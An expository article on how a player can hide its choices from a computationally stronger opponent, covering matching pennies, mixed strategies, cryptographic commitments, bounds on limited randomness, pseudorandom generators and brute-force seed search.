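# Hiding Decisions from an Opponent with More Computing Power: Cryptographic Commitment and Randomness

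## What does it mean to hide a decision from an opponent with more computing power?

Hiding a decision from an opponent with more computing power is a problem in the overlap between game theory and cryptography. It arises when one side of a conflict would gain by learning the other's choice in advance and can use its greater computing power to work it out. Researchers in both fields have studied how much the weaker side can keep secret and what it needs to do so.

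The simplest example is matching pennies, a game in which a player and an opponent each pick heads or tails without seeing the other's pick. Suppose the opponent wins 1 if the picks match and the player wins 1 if they differ. Each cell below gives the player's payoff, then the opponent's.

| | Opponent picks heads | Opponent picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player picks heads | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Player picks tails | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

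If the player is a deterministic computer program, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same output, an opponent with a copy can run it before the round to learn the player's pick. If the copy prints "heads", the opponent plays heads, and the player loses 1 every time. A cleverer program may reason about what the opponent expects, and then about what the opponent expects it to expect, but it still loses because the copy goes through the same reasoning and arrives at the same pick.

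The player can prevent this by flipping a fair coin. Write q for the probability that the player picks heads and p for the probability that the opponent does. The picks match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) rearranges to 1 − q + p(2q − 1). At q = ½ the term with p vanishes, so the probability of a match is ½ whatever the opponent does, and the player's expected payoff is zero even against an opponent who knows all about the coin. At any other q, the opponent can profit by always playing the likelier side. A player who picks heads 90% of the time then loses 0.8 per round on average.

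A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing among actions with fixed probabilities, while a pure strategy involves no randomness. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the only one in matching pennies is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Suppose there were another equilibrium in which the player picked heads less than half the time. The opponent would then do best to always play tails, but in that case the player should always pick heads, which contradicts the supposition.

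Flipping a fair coin limits a player's winnings as well as its losses, because the player doesn't exploit patterns in the opponent's moves. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, point out that randomizing one's own moves can be easy, while recognizing that someone else's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard. This helps a weaker player who only wants to avoid losing, but that player needs a real coin or another source of randomness. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found that none of six language models could reliably produce prescribed probabilities without an outside randomizer.

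More complex games have the same structure. In Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board, an opponent who knows a player's pure strategy can predict every move and is in effect playing ordinary chess. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes an early position in which White gains almost a full pawn on average by randomizing between a frequent knight move and an occasional queen move.

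### What the opponent knows and what it can compute

An opponent with more computing power does not necessarily know more, so a player needs to consider the opponent's knowledge and computing power separately. In matching pennies, the relevant facts an opponent might know are the player's program, the program's seed (a short string of random bits that some programs take in at the start) and the player's past moves.

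An opponent with both the program and the seed needs no advantage in computing power, because it can rerun the program with about as much computation as the player used to run it once. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies games in which language models write programs and read each other's code. In one example, a model read its rival's source, noted that the code was fully deterministic given the public state of the game, and concluded that any strategy able to predict the rival's exact next square could exploit it.

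An opponent can also infer a program from its past moves, though more slowly. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026), twelve language models watched hidden programs play five different games and then wrote code to reproduce their behavior. The models could also design opponents to provoke revealing moves. The best model closed 72% of the behavioral distance between a simple starter program and the hidden one, and the worst closed 34%. Giving a model the reconstructed code measurably improved the counter-strategies it wrote, especially for weaker models. The hidden programs used fixed rules to map game states to actions, so their only protection was the secrecy of their code.

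The case where computing power really counts is the one in which the opponent has the program and the past moves but not the seed. Budinich and Fortnow (2018), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, treat the player as a program fed with random coins and describe what an unlimited opponent would do. It lists every possible outcome of the coins, works out the moves that each would produce, and strikes out the ones that past play has ruled out. Then it bets on the majority of what remains. Take a toy program that stretches a two-bit seed into four moves:

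| Seed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | heads | heads | tails | tails |
| 01 | heads | tails | heads | tails |
| 10 | tails | heads | heads | tails |
| 11 | tails | tails | heads | heads |

Half of the seeds give heads in round 1 and half give tails, so the list doesn't help the opponent guess. If the player opens with heads, that rules out seeds 10 and 11, but the opponent must still guess in round 2. A second heads leaves only seed 00, so the opponent is certain to win the last two rounds.

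With a 256-bit seed, the list would have about 10⁷⁷ lines. No physical computer could go through it, but an opponent with unlimited computing power could. Pseudorandom generators depend on this difference. They are algorithms that stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that limited opponents cannot tell from a random one. If the player flips a fresh fair coin in every round, the list always holds as many continuations with heads as with tails, so reading it faster does not help the opponent. Extra computing power helps only if the known facts determine the choice or at least narrow it down.

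A player with more computing power can have an advantage even when both players have the same information. *Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks* (2012) contains a game in which both players can read the complete input, yet the computationally stronger one still gains an advantage. The result is modest, since the paper doesn't give the size of the advantage and acknowledges that its limits on the players' computation are contrived.

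Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a random choice is given what is already known. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47. The idea goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. *Nautilus' How Shannon Entropy Imposes Fundamental Limits on Communication* (2022) introduces the theory with a coin that has heads on both sides, so reporting how it landed takes no information. A deterministic player's choices likewise have zero entropy for anyone who has its program.

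The entropy that matters to the player is what remains given everything the opponent knows. In the toy example, it starts at two bits, falls to one after the first move and reaches zero after the second. Entropy doesn't measure how much computation it takes to predict the moves, so a million moves generated from a 256-bit seed have at most 256 bits of entropy, however random they look.

### Simulating the player

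An opponent may be able to predict the probability of each action a player might take without being able to predict which one the player will take. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) models this difference formally. Bob sends a robot to play on his behalf, and Alice can pay a fixed cost to analyze the robot before she moves. In pure-strategy simulation, she learns the outcome of the robot's random draws and therefore the exact action it will take. In mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only the probability of each action.

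Their example is rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends Uniform-bot, which uses an internal random number generator to play each action with probability ⅓. With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns only that the odds are equal, which doesn't help her. With pure-strategy simulation, she learns the action and wins every time. Now suppose Bob has three simpler machines, Rock-bot, Paper-bot and Scissors-bot, and picks one at random to send. The overall odds are the same, but either kind of simulation now reveals the action, because Bob made the random draw before Alice ran the simulation, and the machine he sent can play only one action. So a player who faces inspection should make its random draw as late as it can, and somewhere the inspection does not reach.

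The kind of simulation an opponent can carry out depends on what it knows and how much computing power it has. If Uniform-bot's generator is an algorithm with a seed, an opponent who learns the seed, or has enough computing power to work it out, can move from mixed-strategy to pure-strategy simulation. Kovařík and colleagues note that in a fully adversarial setting, Bob might obscure the robot's design to make it take more computation to analyze. This would delay an opponent with limited computing power, but not one with unlimited computing power.

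### Predicting a choice and reading a choice already made

So far the opponent has tried to predict a choice before the player makes it, but a choice can also leak after it is made. Suppose the two play matching pennies by mail and the player has to send its pick first. Even if the player picked by flipping a perfect coin, if it writes "tails" in plain text, the opponent can read the letter, answer "tails" and win.

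Cryptographers do this with a commitment, a message that fixes a value now, conceals it, and can be opened later to reveal it. Damgård and Nielsen (2008), in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, explain it with a box. The sender writes a bit on paper, padlocks the paper in the box, and hands the box over but keeps the key. The receiver cannot learn the bit until the sender opens the box, a property called hiding. The sender cannot change the bit because the receiver has the box. This is called binding.

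A commitment protects a choice only after it has been made, and it doesn't stop an opponent from predicting that choice. A story that Damgård and Nielsen take from the cryptographer Manuel Blum illustrates this. Alice and Bob are divorcing, will speak only by telephone, and want to flip a coin for the car. Alice commits to a random bit and sends Bob the commitment. Bob replies with a bit of his own, and Alice then opens her commitment. The result is 0 if the bits agree and 1 if they differ. If neither player can break the commitment, the result is random as long as at least one player is honest and chooses at random.

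But suppose Alice's "random" bit comes from a program that Bob can run. He can then learn the bit without breaking the commitment, and choose his own so that he wins the car. A commitment hides a value only if the opponent can't reproduce the process that picked it.

The commitment itself also needs randomness. If committing to heads always produced the same message, the receiver could produce that message too, compare it with the one that arrived, and learn the choice. Damgård and Nielsen state that any commitment scheme would be completely insecure unless the sender makes random choices. Dodis, Ong and colleagues prove in *On the (Im)possibility of Cryptography with Imperfect Randomness* that committing to even a single bit is impossible when the parties' only random sources are slightly imperfect, for the kinds of imperfect source they consider. A player with a predictable source therefore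 cannot fix it by applying cryptography to its output.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) wrote that the point of randomizing in a game of pure conflict is to keep the adversary from anticipating one's choice. He added that this works only if the adversary's intelligence service can't discover how the choice is made, how it is recorded and communicated, or any preparations it requires.

### Two meanings of "commitment"

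Schelling is better known for another kind of commitment, and the shared word causes confusion. A strategic commitment means binding oneself to an action or policy so that others see it and respond. One of Schelling's examples is a government whose negotiators work under a law that they cannot change in time. Because the other side can see that their position is firm, it has a reason to give way. He stresses that such tactics depend on both making the commitment and communicating it persuasively.

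Both kinds of commitment bind the person who makes them, but a strategic commitment works only if others know about it, while a cryptographic commitment must hide its value from the receiver until the sender opens it. In matching pennies, visibly binding oneself to heads lets the opponent win. In a bargaining game, sealing "I will not go below $16,000" in an unreadable envelope does not change the other side's calculation. The binding also differs, because a cryptographic commitment stops the sender from claiming to have chosen something else but does not compel the sender to act on the value, or even to open the commitment.

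A player can, however, publish its policy and hide its draw. Announcing "I will flip a fair coin" does not reduce the player's guaranteed expected payoff of zero in matching pennies, because that guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the policy. In some other games, being predictable helps the player, who would then want the opponent to see more.

### Limited and unlimited opponents

How secure a hidden decision is depends on the opponent's computing power. Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues (2009) give the standard definitions in *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function*. Computational security holds only against an opponent with limited computing power, formally one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Statistical security holds against unlimited computing power, except with negligible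 probability, and is called "perfect" if there is no exception. Damgård and Nielsen warn that these definitions concern what happens as keys get longer, so a scheme that meets them may still be easy to break at the key length somebody actually uses.

The difference is again whether the known facts determine the choice. In one scheme that Damgård and Nielsen describe, the sender picks a random large number whose last binary digit is the secret bit and encrypts it with RSA, a widely used public-key system. Only one number fits the encrypted message, so the receiver already has enough information to determine the secret, and only the difficulty of the computation protects it. In a statistically hiding scheme, commitments to heads and commitments to tails look the same, or differ only negligibly, so a faster computer does not help the receiver learn the choice from the message.

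*Fair Games Against an All-Powerful Adversary* (Ostrovsky, Venkatesan and Yung, 1993) considers a device with ordinary, polynomially bounded power that must deal with an infinitely powerful device it does not trust, over a channel with no privacy. The powerful device can hide information from the weak one with encryption, but the weak device has to hide information in the information-theoretic sense, which means that what it sends must not contain the secret, even in scrambled form.

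In principle, the stronger player can hide its choice without randomness. It could play heads if the result of some very long calculation is even and tails if it is odd. That choice has zero entropy for anyone who knows the rule, but a weaker opponent who cannot finish the calculation in time, and has no shortcut to the answer, has to guess. The weaker player cannot do this, because the stronger one can finish any calculation the weaker one can. However, Ostrovsky and colleagues showed that the weaker player can still play any polynomial-length game of partial information against an all-powerful opponent using only a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible for an opponent with limited power to invert on typical inputs.

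## How much randomness does a player need against an opponent with unlimited computing power?

In matching pennies, a player who faces an opponent with unlimited computing power needs one fresh random bit per round. Budinich and Fortnow show that if the player's program can draw only n(1 − γ) random bits over n rounds, an opponent who knows the program can win at least γ points per round on average. Here γ is the fraction of the needed bits that the player lacks. A player with no random bits loses every round, and one with half the bits it needs loses at least half a point per round on average.

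### The majority method

The opponent does this the same way as against the two-bit toy program earlier. It lists the strings of coin flips the player might have made, plays the side that most of them lead to, and crosses off those the player's actual move rules out. If the player has m bits, the list starts with 2ᵐ strings, all equally likely.

The opponent needs no random bits for this. A program that reacts to the opponent's moves is no safer, because the opponent knows its own moves and can work out the reaction each string would produce.

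For example, a player might have one random bit for three rounds and use it to choose between the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-tails-heads. The first move is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the opponent breaks even on average in round 1. Both sequences then continue with tails and heads, so the opponent wins the next two rounds. Its total is 3 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 2, or ⅔ per round. This matches γ exactly, because the player lacked two of the three bits it needed.

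### Why every missing bit costs a point

The proof relies on the opponent gaining something in every round. When a large majority of the strings on the list lead to the same move, the opponent tends to win points. When the list is evenly split, it wins nothing on average but crosses off half of the strings. Budinich and Fortnow combine the two gains in one quantity, φ = W − log₂N, where W is the opponent's winnings so far and N is the number of strings left.

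Let p be the share of the remaining strings that lead to the majority move, so p lies between ½ and 1. The opponent wins the round with probability p and loses it with probability 1 − p, so W rises on average by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A win leaves pN strings on the list, and a loss leaves (1 − p)N. On average, log₂N therefore falls by

H(p) = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is the entropy of a coin that lands on one side with probability p. Altogether φ rises by 2p − 1 + H(p) on average.

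| Majority share p | Average winnings, 2p − 1 | Average fall in log₂N, H(p) | Average rise in φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rise is always at least 1. H is concave, with H(½) = 1 and H(1) = 0, so between those points it lies on or above the straight line 2 − 2p that joins them. Adding 2p − 1 to both sides of H(p) ≥ 2 − 2p gives H(p) + 2p − 1 ≥ 1.

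At the start, W is zero and log₂N is n(1 − γ), so φ begins at −n(1 − γ). After n rounds, its average is at least −n(1 − γ) + n = γn. At least one string always survives, so log₂N cannot be negative, and the opponent's average total winnings are at least the average of φ, and therefore at least γn.

With 80 bits for 100 rounds, φ starts at −80 and rises by at least 1 per round, so the opponent wins at least 20 points on average, equivalent to 60 wins and 40 losses. The average is over the player's coin flips, so a lucky player can do better in a single match.

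*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2018) gives a shorter proof by rearranging the same inequality as 2p − 1 ≥ 1 − H(p). In each round, the player loses at least 1 − H(p), the amount by which the entropy of its move falls short of the one bit in a fair coin flip, and these losses add up over the game. This version also covers players who use sources of randomness other than fair coin flips, because it limits the entropy of the strategy rather than the number of flips.

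### Making the best of too few bits

A player with 80 random bits for 100 rounds can limit its expected loss to 20 points by flipping a fair coin in each of the first 80 rounds and accepting that the opponent may win the last 20. If the player instead spread the bits evenly, it would use a coin with 0.8 bits of entropy in every round. Such a coin lands on its likelier side about 76% of the time, so the player would lose about 0.51 points per round, or 51 in total.

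Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, solve this problem for all two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Let U(h) be the best average payoff a player can guarantee in a single round using a mixed strategy with at most h bits of entropy. As the game gets longer, the best average payoff the player can guarantee with h bits per round approaches cav U(h), where cav U is the lowest concave curve that never falls below U. The player reaches this curve by dividing the game between a strategy with more entropy and one with less, as in the 80 fair rounds followed by 20 predictable ones.

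In matching pennies, cav U is a straight line from −1 at zero bits to 0 at one bit, so a player with h bits of entropy per round loses 1 − h per round. In other games, cav U need not be straight. Optimal play in rock-paper-scissors uses log₂3, or about 1.58 bits per round, and a player with no randomness loses 1 per round. A player who mixes rock and scissors in the ratio 2 to 1 uses only 0.92 bits and loses at most ⅓ per round, less than the 0.42 that a straight line between the two extremes would give.

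Neyman and Okada measure a player's randomness by its strategic entropy, the largest entropy that its sequence of moves can have against any deterministic opponent. Coin flips that never affect a move do not count. The measure grew out of their work on players that use simple machines. Suppose a player may flip as many coins as it likes before the game, but only to pick a deterministic machine with m internal states, which then plays every round. The number of such machines is limited, so the choice has entropy of at most a constant times m log m. If the game lasts far more than m log m rounds, an opponent with unlimited computing power can hold the player to roughly the payoff it would get with no randomness.

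Randomness is less useful to a player when the opponent can partly see it. Valizadeh and Gohari (2017), in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, study a player who gets one random draw X per round while the opponent sees a related signal Y. They show that the player's best guaranteed payoff in a long game depends only on H(X|Y), the entropy left in X for someone who knows Y. If the opponent reads a fair coin correctly 90% of the time, for example, each toss hides about 0.47 bits. In matching pennies with a stake of 1, a player who plays each toss directly loses 0.8 per round on average. The player can cut the loss to about 0.53 by collecting a long block of tosses, extracting nearly fair bits that are hidden from the opponent, and playing those bits in the next block. This works even if the player doesn't know what the opponent saw.

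A team's chances also depend on which members share a random source. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) describes a game that three teammates win only if their picks and the opponent's all match. They can win half the time with one shared source, but only an eighth of the time with separate sources.

### When both sides are short of randomness

If either player has fewer than n random bits, n rounds of matching pennies have no Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each player must earn at least what it could get by switching to the majority method. If player 1 lacks a fraction γ₁ of the n bits and player 2 lacks a fraction γ₂, then player 1's average payoff must be at least γ₂ and player 2's at least γ₁. Because their payoffs sum to zero, both conditions can hold only if γ₁ and γ₂ are both zero.

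An approximate equilibrium can still exist. In a γ-Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain more than γ per round on average by switching strategy. Budinich and Fortnow show that when both players have the same number of coins, such an equilibrium exists exactly when each has at least n(1 − γ). In their construction, both players flip fair coins until they run out, then one always plays heads and the other alternates between heads and tails. They break even in these remaining rounds, but either could win them all by switching, gaining an average of γ per round over the whole game.

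A player needs somewhat fewer coins if the opponent has plenty than if both have the same number. Suppose the player has 85 coins for 100 rounds and plays heads in the last 15, while the opponent plays heads in those rounds with probability ⅔. The opponent wins 5 points on average from these rounds and could win 15 by always playing heads. The player loses 5 on average and could win 5 by always playing tails. Neither can gain more than 10 points, or 0.1 per round, by changing strategy. The rule for equal supplies would require 90 coins.

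A finite supply of random bits can also be enough for an infinite game if later rounds count for less. Suppose the first round is worth 1 and each later round is worth 1% less than the one before, so winning every round is worth 100 in total. By Budinich and Fortnow's formula, 917 random bits per player are enough for an equilibrium in which neither player can gain more than 0.01 by changing strategy.

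### Games that need only a few bits

Hubáček and colleagues prove that in every two-player zero-sum game where optimal play requires randomizing, the randomness a player needs grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If a player needs at least β random bits in every equilibrium of a single round, they need at least βn bits in every equilibrium of n rounds. For 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a player needs about 158 bits. They also show that a player who lacks a fixed fraction of the required bits loses at least a fixed amount per round.

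Outside zero-sum games, a few random bits can be enough for any number of rounds. One example adds two actions to matching pennies. Each cell of the payoff table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Heads | Tails | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −3, 6 | −3, 6 | −3, −3 |
| Heads | 6, −3 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Tails | 6, −3 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −3, −3 |
| Punish | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −4, −4 |

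In a single round, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, which gives both an average payoff of 0. Over n rounds, both players can instead cooperate until the last round and each flip a coin only then, so each uses one random bit however long the game is. If either stops cooperating early, the other plays "punish" for the rest of the game. A player who deviates gains 3 immediately but loses at least 3 afterward, so neither has a reason to deviate.

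The two kinds of game differ in whether players can punish each other. Punishment can reduce a player's average payoff only to its minmax payoff, the lowest that the others can force on it. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives each player exactly its minmax payoff. A player can therefore take a short-term gain in any round and then switch to its safest strategy, because the other side cannot push its average any lower. Each round has to be an equilibrium by itself, which requires random bits. In the game above, the minmax payoff is −3 and the equilibrium payoff is 0, so the others can punish a player who deviates. The threat of punishment deters deviation, as coin flips do in matching pennies.

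Some games that are not zero-sum also leave no room for punishment. Hubáček and colleagues describe another variant of matching pennies in which all three equilibria give both players their minmax payoff of 0. Each player needs at least n random bits to play an equilibrium over n rounds. But each player also has an action that guarantees it 0 even if the opponent predicts it, so a player without any randomness can still avoid losing.

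Hubáček and colleagues left open which games fall between their two classes. Arthaud (2023), in *Playing repeated games with sublinear randomness*, answered this by showing that every repeated game either has equilibria in which all players use a constant amount of randomness, or has only equilibria in which at least one player's use grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Arthaud also counts the random bits that players would need to punish a deviation, while the constant bound of Hubáček and colleagues covers only the bits that players use when nobody deviates.

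For two players, Arthaud proves that constant randomness is enough if a single round has an equilibrium without randomizing. Otherwise, it is enough exactly when the game meets two conditions:

- Some weighted average of the deterministic outcomes pays each player at least as much as the other could hold it to without randomizing.
- Some equilibrium of a single round pays at least one player more than its minmax payoff.

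Matching pennies fails both conditions. A player can always beat an opponent who does not randomize, so the first condition would require both players to average 1 per round, which is impossible because their payoffs sum to zero.

### What the majority method costs

Carrying out the majority method by brute force takes enormous computing power. If the player uses 80 random bits, the opponent's list starts with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ strings. A million machines, each running the player's program a billion times per second, would need about 38 years to go through the list once.

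Budinich and Fortnow point out that counting the strings that lead to heads, even without running through them all, is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is #SAT, the problem of counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Suppose a program reads its coin flips as such an assignment and opens with heads if the formula comes out true. The share of strings that lead to heads is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ. An opponent who could quickly compute this share for every program could also solve #SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

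Estimating the share from a random sample of strings works in the first round but soon becomes impractical. If the player's moves look like fair coin flips, only about one string in a trillion still fits the moves after 40 rounds, so the opponent will already have ruled out almost every string in the sample.

This problem is hard in the worst case, but many programs are far easier to beat. If a program plays its 80 coin flips in order and then plays heads forever, the opponent can win the last 20 rounds without any list. The amount of computation the majority method needs protects a player only if the player's program makes the remaining strings hard to count and leaves the opponent no easier way to predict the next move. Pseudorandom generators are meant to do this against opponents with limited computing power.

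## How much stronger must an opponent be to predict pseudorandom choices?

If an opponent can predict a pseudorandom generator only by trying every seed, each extra bit in the seed doubles the opponent's work. A player with 128 random bits can then play millions of rounds of matching pennies against a vastly faster opponent and lose almost nothing on average. This holds only if the opponent has no better method, so no fixed ratio of computing power makes a player safe.

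### How a short seed produces a long sequence

Budinich and Fortnow describe a generator built from a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that pairs every string of a given length with exactly one string of the same length. The seed consists of two random strings, x and y. For a game of n rounds, the player applies f to x n times, which gives f(x), f(f(x)) and so on.

The player then turns each result into one bit. The bit is 1 if the result has an odd number of 1s in the positions where y has a 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the result is 1011 and y is 0110, only the two middle positions count. They hold a 0 and a 1, so the bit is 1.

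The player uses these bits in reverse order, starting with the one from the last application of f. Each new move therefore comes from a string one step earlier in the chain, which a limited opponent could find only by inverting f, and that is infeasible. The player doesn't need to invert f because it computed the chain forward from x.

A generator that adds one bit to its seed can be used to build one that adds many. Lecture notes for the University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a course on computational complexity, show how to do this by running the generator repeatedly, each time setting aside one bit of the output and using the rest as the next seed. The opponent's advantage in telling the result from random bits grows at most in proportion to the number of runs. If one run gives the opponent an advantage of one in a trillion, a million runs give it at most one in a million.

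### Yao's equivalence

In one natural sense, a generator's output is as good as random if no efficient test can tell it from fair coin flips. Such a test reads a sequence and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the generator's sequences and on coin flips. The generator is pseudorandom if every efficient test has only a negligible advantage.

The other property is that no efficient program that has seen the earlier bits can guess the next one with a probability noticeably above ½. This is the property that matters in matching pennies, because an opponent who guesses right with probability ½ + d wins 2d per round on average.

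The computer scientist Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that the two properties are equivalent. The easy part is showing that a predictable sequence fails a test. Suppose a program can guess the 50th move 60% of the time. The test runs that program and outputs 1 when the guess is right, so it outputs 1 for 60% of these sequences but only 50% of sequences made by coin flips.

The converse is less obvious, since a test may examine the whole sequence without showing which move is predictable. Suppose a test outputs 1 more often on a generator's 100-move sequences than on 100 coin flips, by one percentage point. If we replace the coin flips with the generator's moves one at a time, from the front, the frequency with which the test outputs 1 rises by one percentage point over the 100 replacements. At least one replacement must therefore raise it by 0.01 percentage points or more.

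An opponent can attack the round where that happens. It takes the moves it has already seen, fills in the later rounds with its own coin flips, and runs the test twice, once with heads in the current round and once with tails. If the test outputs 1 for only one of the two, the opponent bets on that one, and otherwise it guesses. It will be right at least 50.01% of the time.

That is a small edge, but it shows that a player doesn't need to worry separately about every pattern an opponent might look for. If no efficient program can predict the next move, none can find a bias, a correlation or any other regularity in the sequence.

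### When a few random bits are enough

An opponent with unlimited computing power can profit from every random bit a player lacks. Budinich and Fortnow show that when both players must compute in polynomial time, they can play n rounds with only n^δ random bits each, for any δ > 0, if and only if one-way functions exist. With δ = ½, for example, each player needs a thousand bits for a game of a million rounds. Neither player can then gain more than n^−k per round on average by switching strategy, for any fixed k and large enough n.

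Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved that if one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators with seeds of n^δ bits. Each player uses such a generator to choose its moves. If an efficient program could beat one of these players by more than a negligible amount, there would be at least one round that the program wins noticeably more than half the time. Playing the program against a sequence and checking who wins that round would then efficiently distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator.

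If one-way functions do not exist, neither do pseudorandom generators. By Yao's theorem, an efficient program could then predict each player's moves better than chance. Payoffs in matching pennies sum to zero, so at least one player has an average payoff of zero or less and would gain by using the predictor to choose moves.

The theorem describes what happens as games get longer, so it is a poor guide to how long a seed should be in a particular game. For a million-round game with δ = 0.1, the formula gives a seed of about four bits, which is so short that anyone could try all 16 possibilities.

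The theorem also depends on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist. According to the University of Ottawa notes, proving this would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough by itself, because it would only imply that such problems have some hard instances, and a player who draws a random seed needs typical instances to be hard.

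### Learning the opponent's seed

Hubáček and colleagues extend the negative half of this result from matching pennies to every two-player zero-sum game in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the others. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient opponent can beat any player whose number of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Their result also covers strategies that react to the opponent's earlier moves.

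Their method treats the player's random string as a hidden state that influences everything the player does in public. Moni Naor, one of the three, and Guy Rothblum had earlier designed an algorithm for learning such a state. Given enough public outputs, it produces a hypothesis that predicts the next output nearly as well as someone who knows the hidden state. The number of outputs it needs is proportional to the length of the hidden state. The algorithm runs in polynomial time only if one-way functions do not exist.

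In a repeated game, the opponent uses the algorithm as follows:

1. It plays its safest mixed strategy, which guarantees it the value of the game in each round, and feeds the player's moves into the learning algorithm.
2. When the algorithm produces a hypothesis, the opponent works out the player's likely next action and plays the best response to it.
3. It then goes back to its safest strategy.

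Because the player's random string is much shorter than the game, the algorithm finishes before the game ends. The opponent gains a constant amount c in the round where it uses the hypothesis and expects to lose nothing in the others, so its average gain over n rounds is c/n.

An unlimited opponent can win much more than this. It can use the majority method to win nearly every round against a player who has almost no random bits. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether an efficient opponent could also gain a constant amount per round if one-way functions did not exist, even in matching pennies.

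### Trading running time for random bits

A player who can compute for longer than its opponent needs even fewer random bits. Budinich and Fortnow consider a game of n rounds in which the opponent can use at most n^k steps, for some fixed k, while the player can use a larger polynomial number. The player then needs M log₂ n random bits, where M is a constant that depends on k. For a thousand rounds and M = 4, that is about 40 bits.

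The player does this with a different kind of generator, which takes more computing power to run than the opponent has. The University of Ottawa notes describe a construction by Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson. It starts with a function that the player can compute but whose output the opponent cannot predict much better than by guessing. The player picks many subsets of the seed's bits, any two of which have few bits in common, and applies the function to each subset to get one move. Because the subsets overlap so little, knowing the earlier results hardly helps the opponent predict the next one.

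This refines the earlier trick, in which a stronger player hides its choice behind a calculation too long for the opponent to finish. It needs its own assumption, that some problem can be solved in exponential time but not by circuits below a certain exponential size. The notes call this widely believed, though their author knows of no natural example.

The weaker player cannot make this trade, because it works only against an opponent who lacks the time to try every seed. A seed of M log₂ n bits has only n^M possible values, which is polynomial in n. With n = 1,000 and M = 4, there are about a trillion. An opponent with more time can run the generator on each one and keep the seeds that match the moves so far.

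In Budinich and Fortnow's equilibrium, the player with less time uses an ordinary cryptographic generator seeded with n^δ random bits. The generator takes little computation to run, but it must withstand any polynomial-time opponent, including one that can compute for much longer than the player. The weaker player therefore needs a longer seed than the stronger one, and its strategy depends on the existence of one-way functions.

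### Searching for the seed

The faster the opponent can search, the longer the seed should be. Suppose a generator has no known weakness, so the opponent has to try the seeds one by one. Each move it observes rules out about half of the remaining seeds. After roughly 128 rounds against a 128-bit seed, only the right one is likely to be left. The opponent then has enough information to win every later round, but it still has to search for the seed.

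The table shows how long it takes to try every seed at a trillion guesses per second, and at a million times that speed. On average, a search finds the seed halfway through.

| Seed length | At 10¹² guesses per second | At 10¹⁸ guesses per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 seconds | 1.1 microseconds |
| 64 bits | 7 months | 18 seconds |
| 80 bits | 38,000 years | 14 days |
| 128 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ years | 1.1 × 10¹³ years |
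| 256 bits | 3.7 × 10⁵⁷ years | 3.7 × 10⁵¹ years |

Each time the opponent's speed doubles, the player needs one more random bit in its seed to stay equally safe. A million is about 2²⁰, so a millionfold speedup requires about 20 more bits, which the player has to generate only once. If the opponent's speed doubled every year, adding 50 bits to the seed today would offset 50 years of speedups.

When only computing speed matters, the weaker player has a large advantage. Each bit it adds to its random seed takes one more coin flip and slightly more computation, but doubles the opponent's work.

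### Faster computers and better algorithms

A better algorithm can cancel this advantage, because it lets the opponent skip most of the search. The security of RSA, for example, depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Trying every possible prime factor of an 862-bit number would take far longer than any search in the table, but mathematicians have known much faster methods for decades. *New RSA number factored*, a post from September 2026, estimates that an RSA key of that length is only about as secure as a 74-bit secret that an attacker has to guess, and that a 2,048-bit key is about as secure as a 107-bit secret.

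The record for factoring one of the challenge numbers used to test RSA was 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on September 3, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one on September 19. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both prime factors of the larger number, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

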